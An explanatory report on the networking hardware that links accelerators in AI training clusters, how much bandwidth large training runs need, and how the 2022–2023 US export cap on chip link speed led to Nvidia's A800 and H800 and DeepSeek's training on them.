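# Restrictions on high-speed interconnects, optical switches and signal processors for AI training clusters

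## What joins the chips in an AI training cluster?

Companies train large AI models on clusters, groups of thousands of accelerators that work on one model at the same time. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Huawei Ascend chip. No single accelerator could hold a large model or process its training data in a reasonable time, so each takes a share of the work and they constantly exchange results. The links that carry this traffic make up the interconnect. If the links are slow, the accelerators sit idle until data arrives.

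A government that wants to limit who can train such models can therefore restrict the links as well as the chips, or instead of them. The United States capped link speed in its export rules for China in October 2022 and removed the cap a year later. More recently, Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) discusses reports that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models of optical transceiver, a part that American clusters use in huge numbers. The effect of any such measure depends on which parts connect two accelerators, how fast they are and who makes them.

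### Inside the rack

During training, each accelerator uses its share of the data to calculate gradients, which give the size and direction of every adjustment to the model. The accelerators then add their gradients together so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. Engineers call an exchange in which many accelerators combine or share data a collective operation. Suppose that a Blackwell GPU, from the Nvidia generation inside many of today's largest clusters, has to send one gigabyte of gradients to the GPU next to it.

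Circuits along the edge of the chip, called SerDes (serialiser/deserialisers), combine data from many slow internal wires into a few very fast streams of bits. The streams travel over NVLink, Nvidia's own link between GPUs, through copper cables to an NVLink switch chip in the same rack and then through other cables to the neighbouring GPU. This is the scale-up network, whose links are fast enough that a small group of accelerators works almost as one. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack the group has 72 GPUs, and LightCounting, a market research firm for optical parts, counted 18 switch chips and 5,184 copper cables. The newest NVLink switch chips also do some of the addition as gradients pass through, which Nvidia says can halve the traffic of a summing operation. Nvidia designs every chip on this route. AMD and the big cloud companies are building their own scale-up networks.

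The speed of NVLink is a good place to learn the units, because they mislead so easily. Network engineers count in bits per second (Gb/s) and chip makers often count in bytes (GB/s), with eight bits to a byte. A link also carries data in both directions at once, and some figures add the two directions together. A Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink ports, each of which carries 400 Gb/s one way:

- 18 × 400 Gb/s = 7,200 Gb/s one-way
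- 7,200 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 900 GB/s one-way
- 900 GB/s × 2 = 1,800 GB/s, both ways added

Nvidia advertises NVLink's speed in bytes, counting both directions: 1,800 GB/s, or 3,600 GB/s for its newer Rubin generation. For the cards that connect a GPU to the wider network, it quotes bits, one way. NVLink at 1,800 GB/s is therefore nine times as fast as an 800 Gb/s card, not a little over twice as fast, as the bare numbers suggest. Nvidia has confused the units itself. *Appendix B*, its parts list for clusters of GB300 racks, gives the speed of the 800 Gb/s card as 800 GB/s.

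Copper limits the size of the scale-up network. A copper wire loses more of a signal the faster the signal changes and the further it travels. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the limit at two metres at best once each lane (a single channel within the link) carries 200 Gb/s. Lanes in the first NVLink ran at a tenth of that speed. Light in a glass fibre loses very little over hundreds of metres, but turning electricity into light and back is expensive and uses power. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that optics would have needed 20 kilowatts per NVL72 rack just to drive the NVLink connections. So Nvidia packs its GPUs tightly enough for copper to reach them all, and a coming rack called Kyber will hold 144.

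### Out to another rack

To reach a GPU thirty metres away, the same gigabyte travels over the scale-out network, which joins the racks into a cluster. It first passes through a network card, which cuts the data into packets, labels each with an address and paces their release to prevent congestion further along. In Nvidia's current designs, each GPU has its own network card connection, which runs at 800 Gb/s one-way for the ConnectX-8 in a GB300 rack and 1,600 Gb/s for the ConnectX-9 in a Rubin rack. Sending the gigabyte takes ten milliseconds at 800 Gb/s, compared with a little over one millisecond on NVLink. Broadcom and AMD sell competing cards.

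The packets follow one of two standards, InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand became established in supercomputing, and Nvidia is its dominant supplier. Ethernet is the common standard in ordinary data centres, and several companies, including Nvidia, make equipment for it. Both now run at 800 Gb/s per port, and Nvidia offers Rubin racks with either. Large clusters use Ethernet too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet to enable the world's largest AI supercomputer*, Elon Musk's xAI chose it for Colossus when that machine had 100,000 GPUs.

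The signal passes from the card into an optical transceiver, a plug-in module about the size of a finger, with an electrical connector at one end and fibre at the other. Four of its parts matter here.

- The digital signal processor (DSP) comes first. The electrical signal arrives smeared after its trip across the circuit board, and the DSP restores its timing and corrects errors. It also encodes the bits as four levels of signal strength instead of two, so that each pulse carries two bits. Broadcom and Marvell, both American, make most of these chips.
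- A laser supplies a steady beam. Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan are leading makers.
- A modulator varies the beam to match the signal from the DSP. Some lasers come with the modulator on the same piece of material.
- A photodetector does the reverse job for incoming light, turning it back into current.

A separate industry assembles these parts into transceivers by the million, positioning them to within nanometres. Chinese companies lead it, above all Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink. The standard speeds in 2026 are 800 Gb/s and, for the newest clusters, 1.6 Tb/s in each direction. Caixin Global (2026) reported a forecast that transceivers of 800 Gb/s and faster would make up more than 60% of shipments by the end of the year, and that over 63 million transceivers of 400 Gb/s and faster would ship in total.

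The fibre has no practical speed limit at these distances, and firms such as Corning in the United States and YOFC in China make it in bulk. Reach depends mostly on the type of fibre and transceiver. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives a reach of about 50 metres for the cheaper multimode transceivers and 500 metres to two kilometres for single-mode ones, which can cost two and a half times as much. These limits affect how data centres are designed. Microsoft's Fairwater data centres stack GPUs on two floors and run cables through the ceiling, which, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, lets more GPUs fit within range of the transceivers.

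Another transceiver at the far end of the fibre turns the light back into an electrical signal for a switch. The switch chip reads each packet's address and forwards the packet through the right port. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 handles 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports at 800 Gb/s each way. Its main rival is Broadcom's Tomahawk line. One switch cannot reach every rack, so the packet usually goes up to a second layer of switches and back down before it reaches the receiving GPU's network card. It passes through a new pair of transceivers on each fibre.

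The number of ports on each switch determines how many layers of switches a cluster of a given size needs. If every switch has *k* ports and the network has *L* layers, it can join at most 2(*k*/2)^*L* accelerators, because each switch below the top layer uses half its ports for links down and half for links up. With 128 ports, two layers can join 8,192 accelerators and three can join 524,288. With 512 ports, two layers can join 131,072. An operator can also split each port into two at half the speed, which quadruples the maximum size of a two-layer network. A cap on port speed would therefore give each accelerator a slower link without limiting the size of the cluster.

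### Designs that leave parts out

Patel and colleagues estimate that an 800 Gb/s transceiver draws 16 to 17 watts, of which the DSP uses six or seven. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) are transceivers that omit the DSP and rely on the chips at either end to correct the signal. In a large GB300 cluster, they would cut transceiver power by about a third. Buyers have mostly avoided them because a DSP lets almost any module work with almost any switch, and without one the operator has to match the parts more carefully.

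Co-packaged optics move the optical parts from the plug-in module into the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels a few centimetres at most, instead of 15 to 30, and again needs no DSP. Patel and colleagues estimate that this design uses four to five watts for the same 800 Gb/s. But networking uses only about 9% of the power in a big cluster, so the whole site saves 2 to 4%. Technicians also can't simply swap out a bad module, and a failure can take down dozens of ports. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues expected slow adoption in scale-out networks and much more use, later in the decade, in scale-up networks, where fibre would free the GPUs from the two-metre limit. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of Huang's March keynote, the first co-packaged Ethernet switch was already in full production, and both copper and optical scale-up were planned for a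 later generation. A restriction on transceivers or their DSPs would miss this kind of switch unless it was written to include co-packaged optics.

An optical circuit switch works without a switch chip. It steers light from one fibre to another, typically with tiny mirrors, without converting it into an electrical signal. It cannot read addresses, so it suits connections that stay unchanged for a while. It also has no data rate of its own, so a rule that uses a speed threshold is hard to apply to it. Google is the best-known user. As of 2024, it used these switches to join racks of 64 of its TPU accelerators into groups of up to 8,960 accelerators. Google designs its own switches, while Lumentum and Coherent make theirs for sale to other companies.

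### How many transceivers a cluster needs

Nvidia's parts list for 576 GB300 GPUs in eight racks includes 2,304 transceiver modules of 800 Gb/s for the network between GPUs, or four per GPU. Of these, 576 are at the cards, 576 are at the switch ports facing them and 1,152 are between switches. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 18,500 transceivers for "a single NVIDIA GB200 cluster", but that number means little without the size of the cluster.

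Patel and colleagues calculate that a cluster of about 18,000 GB300 GPUs with two layers of InfiniBand switches needs 18,432 modules of 800 Gb/s and 27,648 of 1.6 Tb/s, or 46,080 altogether. The ratio falls to 2.5 modules per GPU because each of the faster modules serves two links. The foundation's figure of "nearly 18,500" is close to 18,432 and may come from it. If so, it covers only the modules at the GPUs' own network cards and leaves out the 27,648 in the switches.

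LightCounting estimated that Eos, an Nvidia supercomputer from the Hopper generation (before Blackwell), used about 22,000 transceiver modules of 800 Gb/s. Its servers had about 5,120 network ports. Bigger clusters need more network layers and so more transceivers per GPU. In Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, a transcript of his March 2025 speech, Huang gave the example of a cluster of 250,000 GPUs with six transceivers each, at 30 watts and $1,000 per transceiver. That comes to 1.5 million transceivers, $1.5 billion and 45 megawatts.

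A cluster still needs parts once it is running. Patel and Nishball calculated that if each link from a card to its first switch failed once in five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure after about 26 minutes. A restart clears many faults, but operators still have to keep spares on site, so a cut in supply would eventually affect clusters that already have all their parts.

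### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on most commercial technology with possible military uses. It gives each entry on its list of controlled items an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. An exporter finds its product's code, then checks it against the destination, the buyer and the intended use to see whether the export needs a licence. BIS may grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse, and for the most sensitive goods and countries its default is to refuse. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of named foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, often even for everyday items that others in the same country can buy freely. The rules can apply to goods made outside the United States if they contain enough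 controlled American content or are made with certain American technology or tools.

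## How much bandwidth does a large training run need?

The bandwidth a large training run needs depends on how engineers divide the work among the accelerators, and they choose the division to suit their network, so there is no single figure. If the links are slower, engineers may simply divide the work differently and accept slower training. Estimating how much slower requires knowing what the accelerators send one another and when.

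Training is a long series of steps. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of text forward through the model's layers to get predictions. The text is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the intermediate results that pass between layers are called activations. The accelerators then work backward through the layers to calculate the gradients, and update the parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model.

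### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives each full copy of the model, called a replica, a different part of the batch. The replicas work independently until the end of the step, when they add their gradients together. The amount of data they send depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text they processed. In a popular variant, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each accelerator saves memory by storing only a slice of the parameters. It fetches the rest from the other accelerators layer by layer, shortly before it needs them.

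Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer across a group of accelerators. Each accelerator uses only part of the layer's parameters, so the group has to combine partial results after every one or two multiplications. A 126-layer model needs about 500 of these exchanges each time a piece of text passes forward and backward through it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, engineers use this method only over very fast links with little delay, such as NVLink.

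Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a block of consecutive layers. Each accelerator sends its activations to the one with the next block, and gradients travel back in the opposite direction. This traffic is light, but accelerators late in the pipeline are idle until the first work reaches them. Splitting the batch into micro-batches shortens the wait. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, a simple schedule leaves each accelerator idle for (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time, or 48% with 16 stages and 16 micro-batches. If each accelerator holds eight layers from different parts of the model instead of eight consecutive layers, the idle time falls to about 10%, but pipeline traffic rises about eightfold.

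Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, so every such layer needs one exchange to deliver the tokens and another to return the results. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all because any accelerator may have to send data to any other.

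Large runs combine several of these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Tensor parallelism stayed inside each server, where NVLink joins eight of Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 GPUs. Pipeline and data parallelism ran over Ethernet at 400 Gb/s per GPU. For very long texts, Meta added context parallelism, which divides a single text among GPUs. Data parallelism used the longest routes because it tolerates delay best. The top layer of switches in Meta's network connected pods of 3,072 GPUs, so a run on 16,384 GPUs had to send some of its traffic through that layer. The layer had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to communicate across it at full speed.

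Meta's layout was probably close to the best one for its hardware. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a software model of machine learning systems, searched for the fastest layout for the same model and cluster, and also produced 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism.

### What it costs to add gradients

The operation that sums gradients is an all-reduce: each participant starts with its own numbers and ends with the total. In the usual method, *N* accelerators form a ring and cut their data into *N* parts. Each accelerator passes one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After *N* − 1 rounds, every accelerator holds the finished total for one part. Another *N* − 1 rounds carry the finished parts to everyone else. Each round moves 1/*N* of the data, so for data of size *S*:

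- amount each accelerator sends = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*
- time = that amount ÷ one-way bandwidth

The formula leaves out the small fixed delay in each round. Each accelerator sends 1.75 times the size of the data when there are eight accelerators and 1.98 times when there are 128, so adding accelerators hardly changes how much each one sends. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that accelerators can't do the sum with less traffic than this unless the switches do some of the adding.

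### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration. It uses the published dimensions of Llama 3 405B and ignores overlap, which means it assumes that the accelerators stop computing whenever they communicate. The inputs are:

- 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, with a hidden size of 16,384 (the number of values that represent each token between layers)
- 16 million tokens per step
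- 16,384 accelerators, each sustaining 400 TFLOP/s (400 trillion arithmetic operations per second)
- 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, so that 128 accelerators hold one replica and there are 128 replicas
- two bytes for every value sent

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 3.9 × 10^19 operations for the step. The cluster performs 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so computing the step takes 5.9 seconds.

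**Gradient exchange.** Each accelerator holds 1/128 of the parameters, about 3.2 billion, whose gradients take up 6.3 GB. In an all-reduce across 128 replicas, each accelerator sends 12.6 GB. A 400 Gb/s network card carries 50 GB/s in each direction, so sending the data takes 0.25 seconds.

**Tensor parallelism** requires four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each replica processes 125,000 tokens, whose activations at one layer take up 4.1 GB. With just under eight layers per accelerator, there are 31.5 all-reduces of 7.2 GB each, or 226 GB in total. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) notes that NVLink on an H100 carries 450 GB/s one-way, half the advertised figure, so the exchange takes 0.5 seconds.

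Pipeline traffic is small enough to leave out. It is about 1 GB per accelerator, or 8 GB when the layers are spread out to reduce idle time, and even 8 GB takes less than 0.2 seconds to transfer.

| Link speeds, one-way | Gradient exchange | Tensor exchange | Whole step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up 450 GB/s, scale-out 50 GB/s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 6.7 s | – |
| Scale-out halved to 25 GB/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 6.9 s | 4% |
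| Scale-up cut to 200 GB/s | 0.25 s | 1.1 s | 7.3 s | 9% |
| No scale-up network, everything at 50 GB/s | 0.25 s | 4.5 s | 10.7 s | 60% |

Cutting the fast link's speed by more than half, to match the H800 that Nvidia made for China, reduces training speed here by about a tenth. Losing the scale-up network reduces it far more, because tensor parallelism sends 18 times as much data as the gradient exchange does.

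Two of the inputs understate how much network speed affects step time. Meta measured 400 TFLOP/s over the real run, so that rate already includes idle time and any communication that did not overlap with computation. If the 5.9 seconds covers the whole normal step, the last two rows of the table become increases of 11% and 68%. Meta also used four bytes per value for the first half of the gradient exchange, which raises the exchange to about 19 GB and 0.38 seconds.

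The 60% figure also has a weakness in the other direction, because nobody would keep this layout without a scale-up network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers servers whose GPUs communicate only over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a computer's components, at 32 to 64 GB/s. It estimates that 8-way tensor parallelism runs 10 to 30 times slower on these servers and advises against going beyond two-way. An operator would instead use longer pipelines, which add idle time, or more sharding, which adds traffic on the scale-out network.

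### How overlap hides the traffic

Real runs do much of their communication while they compute. The gradients for the last layers are ready first, so the accelerators can start adding them up while they calculate the others. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, part of Google's guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this exchange as off the critical path, since no other calculation in the backward pass has to wait for it. With perfect overlap, a step takes only as long as the slower of computing and communicating, so the 0.25 seconds in the example would add nothing to the step. At a quarter of the bandwidth, the exchange would take one second, still well under the backward pass's four seconds or so. A run with micro-batches has less time for this overlap, because an accelerator's gradients are not final until the last micro-batch's backward pass reaches it.

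The communication in tensor parallelism is harder to hide behind computation. The next multiplication depends on the combined result, so the accelerators wait unless they have other work to do. This is another reason the speed of the scale-up network matters so much.

*MegaScale* (2024), a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reports results from training a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs. Overlapping the communication for data, tensor and pipeline parallelism with computation raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points. Utilisation here is the share of the GPUs' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs.

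Published utilisation figures for large runs are fairly close together:

- ByteDance's fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as it went from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs with the same 175-billion-parameter model and a fixed batch.
- Meta reached 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, and attributes the drop to the smaller batch that each replica had to work on. Training on long texts brought it down to 38%.
- Google managed 46.2% for its PaLM model on 6,144 of its TPU chips, according to *MLSYSIM*, with only the data-centre network between the two halves of the cluster.

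With a good network, a run can double or quadruple in size and lose only a few percentage points of utilization. These figures don't show how much a worse network would lower utilization. Meta's runs left more than half of the H100's theoretical speed unused, but slow memory and pipeline idle time explain part of that.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need more

The example used a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. The accelerators therefore do far less arithmetic per token than the model's size suggests, which leaves less time in which to hide communication.

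At the same time there is more to send. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on its training software, gives the number of values that each GPU sends in one all-to-all as roughly

*T* × *K* × *h* × (*E* − 1)/*E*

where *T* is the number of tokens on the GPU, *K* the number of experts that each token visits, *h* the hidden size and *E* the number of GPUs that share the experts. Delivering the tokens and collecting the results takes two of these. If the router picks eight experts, the activations of each token make up to eight trips out and eight back, in every such layer.

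The amount of data exchanged stops growing once *E* is large, but more of it has to leave the server. *Piper* (2026) reports that in a benchmark of all-to-all exchanges on 2 to 64 GPUs, bandwidth fell sharply as soon as the group extended beyond one server. Nvidia estimates that these exchanges can take up to 60% of training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3 if engineers do nothing about them.

Nvidia reports that overlapping communication with computation reduces the time spent waiting for data from 30–40% of a training step to under 5%, although the computation becomes somewhat less efficient. More efficient routing also helps. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which covers a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, describes a three-stage exchange. The servers first share their data with one another, then each server discards what its own experts don't need, and finally the accelerators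 inside it distribute the rest over their faster links. With experts spread over 16 devices, throughput rose by about 15%. A larger scale-up network also keeps more of the traffic on fast links, which is one attraction of racks that join 72 GPUs by NVLink.

### What happens when the links slow down

Few researchers have slowed the network of a real cluster and timed training on it. In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) used servers with four H100s each and capped every network card at 100 Gb/s instead of 400. Training for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 ran 1.5 times slower on 24 GPUs with FSDP, and 2.4 times slower on 16 GPUs with FSDP between servers and tensor parallelism inside them.

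These losses are much larger than the example would predict. In the example, cutting the scale-out network to a quarter of its speed adds 0.75 seconds, or 11%, to a 6.7-second step. The difference is probably due to the layout. FSDP has to fetch parameters over the network as well as add up gradients, whereas Meta's layout kept the heaviest traffic on NVLink. Kim and colleagues also gave each GPU a single text at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the traffic.

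In another test, slowing one of 16 servers halved the speed of a 64-GPU run of Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, because a collective operation can't finish until its slowest member does. An operator who makes up for a shortage with a few slower parts may therefore slow the entire cluster.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues tested using fewer GPUs and keeping some of the data in the servers' ordinary memory. At 100 Gb/s, eight GPUs working this way achieved 161 TFLOP/s each, compared with 112 for each GPU in the normal 16-GPU run. This used each chip more efficiently, but the eight together were still about 28% slower than the 16.

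In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded every exchange in real training runs, then calculated how long the same sequence would take with scale-out links of 10 to 1,600 Gb/s. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, going from 100 to 200 Gb/s roughly halved the time per step. Speeds above 800 Gb/s brought little further gain, and moving to 1,600 Gb/s would nearly double the cost of the network.

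Bandwidth hardly affected their other training run, which used 4,096 GPUs in GB200 racks to train Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from xAI. Mixture-of-experts models differ widely in how much bandwidth they need, so this result need not contradict Nvidia's account of them. Grok-1 has only eight large experts per layer and uses two of them per token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of small ones, so Grok-1 does more arithmetic for each value it sends.

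The method ignores congestion, so it gives the shortest possible time. For Grok, that came within 10% of the measured time at full scale. The method also holds the software's recorded schedule and the speed of the GPUs fixed. With a slower network, engineers would adjust the schedule, which would reduce the slowdown. Faster GPUs would increase it, because they would finish their arithmetic sooner and then wait for the same links.

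The bandwidth a run needs also depends on the size of the cluster. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) reports a simulation of training Llama 3.1 405B with a fixed batch size on 128 to 4,096 GPUs. The simulation compared networks that give each server 400 or 200 GB/s one-way, using the best layout for each. The slower network made no difference up to 2,048 GPUs, but at 4,096 it made training 1.64 times slower.

How To Scale Your Model gives a simple rule that explains this kind of sharp drop. With data parallelism, an accelerator can fully overlap communication with computation as long as its share of the batch, in tokens, exceeds its arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth. For Google's TPU v5p, the minimum is about 2,550 tokens per chip if the exchange uses one of the three dimensions of the chip's network, and 850 if it uses all three. Halving the bandwidth doubles the minimum, and spreading a fixed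 batch over twice as many chips halves each chip's share, so a run can be well above the threshold at one size and below it at the next. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, extra text in each step does little to improve the update.

Far below data-centre speeds, training slows almost in proportion to the loss of bandwidth. *ResBM* (2026) reports that an ordinary pipeline-parallel run of a 2-billion-parameter model processed 21,700 tokens per second with 10 Gb/s between stages and about 220 with 80 Mb/s. The run was 99 times slower with 125 times less bandwidth. Training over such slow links calls for methods that compress the data or communicate rarely.

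### Does the need grow with the size of the run?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a theoretical model to simulate three-month training runs of increasing size, including runs too large for any existing cluster. They chose the best mix of parallelism for each run and looked for the size at which utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models on H100 servers with 400 Gb/s per GPU between them, utilisation fell below this threshold at about 2 × 10^28 operations in total, about 500 times the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train Llama 3 405B. The older A100 reached the threshold slightly later, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia had increased the H100's arithmetic speed by more than the speed of its links and memory.

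This limit depends strongly on bandwidth. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the largest efficient run varies with the fourth power of network bandwidth, provided nothing else limits it. Halving the bandwidth of the scale-out links would then make the largest run 16 times smaller, or a little over 10^27 operations, which is still some 30 times the size of the Llama run. The limit in the full simulation is less sensitive, at least to increases in bandwidth. When every link in the cluster ran at NVLink speed, nine times as fast, the limit rose only 20-fold, to 4 × 10^29, because delays and the GPUs' own memory became the bottleneck.

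All of these estimates are uncertain because they depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows as models improve, which was poorly understood in 2024. Under a more generous assumption from the research literature, Epoch AI raises the H100 limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30, and under another, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3 × 10^33. Because the estimate can shift by five orders of magnitude, it is a poor basis for a precise cap on link speed.

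Delay imposes a firmer limit than bandwidth does. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, and each training step has to wait for the previous step. Under the baseline assumptions, this means no three-month run could exceed about 2 × 10^31 operations, however many GPUs it used. A cap on bandwidth would not change that limit.

Slow links impose no such ceiling. Past the efficient range, extra accelerators still speed up the run, but each contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilisation would typically fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Doubling the training speed would then take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many GPUs. A developer with spare chips and electricity can make up for slow links this way, but one that is already short of chips can't.

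## What happened when the United States capped the speed of links between chips?

From October 2022 to October 2023, US export rules required a licence to sell an AI chip to China only if the chip was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips, left their AI arithmetic speed unchanged and kept selling them in China, where companies used them to train large models. BIS then dropped the link-speed test and tightened its limits on arithmetic.

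### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. The entry covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, with both directions and all its connections added together.
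- Its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, came to 4,800 or more when multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

The rule multiplied operations per second by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or with 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. BIS used the highest speeds in the manufacturer's brochures, and counted a chip as reaching 600 GB/s if someone could reprogram it to do so. The link total included PCIe and NVLink, but not the connection to the chip's working memory.

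The A100, Nvidia's leading training chip before the H100, scores 4,992 on arithmetic performance, and its NVLink carries exactly 600 GB/s. BIS appears to have set the thresholds to cover the A100.

BIS presumably required both conditions because a chip with fast arithmetic and slow links is still good for jobs that fit on a few chips, but less useful in a training cluster. According to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2023), US officials also wanted to avoid a shock so great that Chinese companies would abandon American chips and redouble their efforts to make their own.

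A manufacturer can escape a rule that sets two thresholds by falling short of either. BIS used an either/or test in a lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, which covered chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 GB/s of links, according to Berkeley Lab's summary. But a chip in that tier did not need a licence for China unless another rule applied, such as a ban on the buyer.

### The A800 and H800

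Nvidia had some warning, because the Commerce Department had already imposed export controls on the A100 and other advanced chips in late August 2022. Nvidia expected those controls to affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter. In early November, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese server makers were advertising a replacement called the A800. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter, which was at most a few weeks after BIS published the rule and possibly before. It also said nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit.

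The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia did not publish the chip's specifications, but Reuters saw a sheet that listed its link speed as 400 GB/s.

| Chip | NVLink, both ways added | 16-bit arithmetic | Score under the 2022 rule | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 4,992 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 4,992 | No |
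| H100 | 900 GB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | about 15,800 | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | about 15,800 | No |

PCIe adds another 128 GB/s to the H800, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is below the 600 GB/s cap. The H800 scored more than three times the arithmetic threshold, so it was legal to sell only because its link speed was under the cap.

Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI training hardly uses. The Reuters story described a ceiling on such high-precision arithmetic as one of the rule's two main parts. ECCN 3A090 has no such ceiling, but a separate control on supercomputers does count 64-bit operations, which may be why Nvidia made the change.

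The A800 lost a third of the A100's link speed and the H800 lost more than half of the H100's, because the limit stayed the same while Nvidia's links got faster. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said at the time that the gap between the Chinese and the unrestricted chips would "grow quickly over time". He was right about the links, since a Chinese version of a Blackwell GPU would have had less than a third of the normal 1,800 GB/s if the rule had survived. But the rule would not have limited how fast the GPU could do arithmetic.

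### What people expected it to cost

Lee quoted Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. When the H800 came out, Tom's Hardware also expected a significant loss of performance.

People who trained models were less worried. Experts told Reuters that the H800 would take 10 to 30% longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Naveen Rao, whose company MosaicML helped customers train models on limited hardware, also put the slowdown at 10 to 30%. He thought better algorithms could make up for the slower links and didn't expect link speed to become a real barrier for perhaps ten years. Another industry source said Alibaba or Baidu could afford a training run even if it took twice as long and cost $20 million instead of $10 million.

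None of these figures came from a published test, but the lower end agrees with the worked example of a dense 405-billion-parameter model. In that example, cutting NVLink to the H800's speed lengthened each training step by 9 to 11%.

Tencent, one of the largest Chinese buyers, estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time for its biggest model from 11 days to four. Tencent was comparing the H800 with its older equipment, not with the H100, so the estimate doesn't measure how much the cap slowed training. It does show why Chinese companies still wanted the chip. Taipei Times also quoted Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, who argued that the restriction would have hurt more if models had kept growing as fast as the industry had expected two years earlier.

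### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

The best-documented training run on the slowed chips produced DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight (DeepSeek, 2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, or 685 billion including an add-on module that predicts further tokens.

Training took 2.788 million GPU hours. The main run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, used 2.664 million, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and fine-tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek valued the training at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it is far from the full cost of developing the model.

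The follow-up paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVLink on the H800 carries 200 GB/s one-way, of which about 160 is usable in practice. Each GPU also had its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card, which carries 50 GB/s one-way, of which about 40 is usable. DeepSeek's engineers changed the model's design in several ways to suit these links.

Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism in training because it depends heavily on NVLink, and the H800's slower version made it inefficient. They used 16-way pipeline parallelism, spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers and added data parallelism. Each GPU then had more to hold in memory, so the engineers found ways to save space. For example, they recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory.

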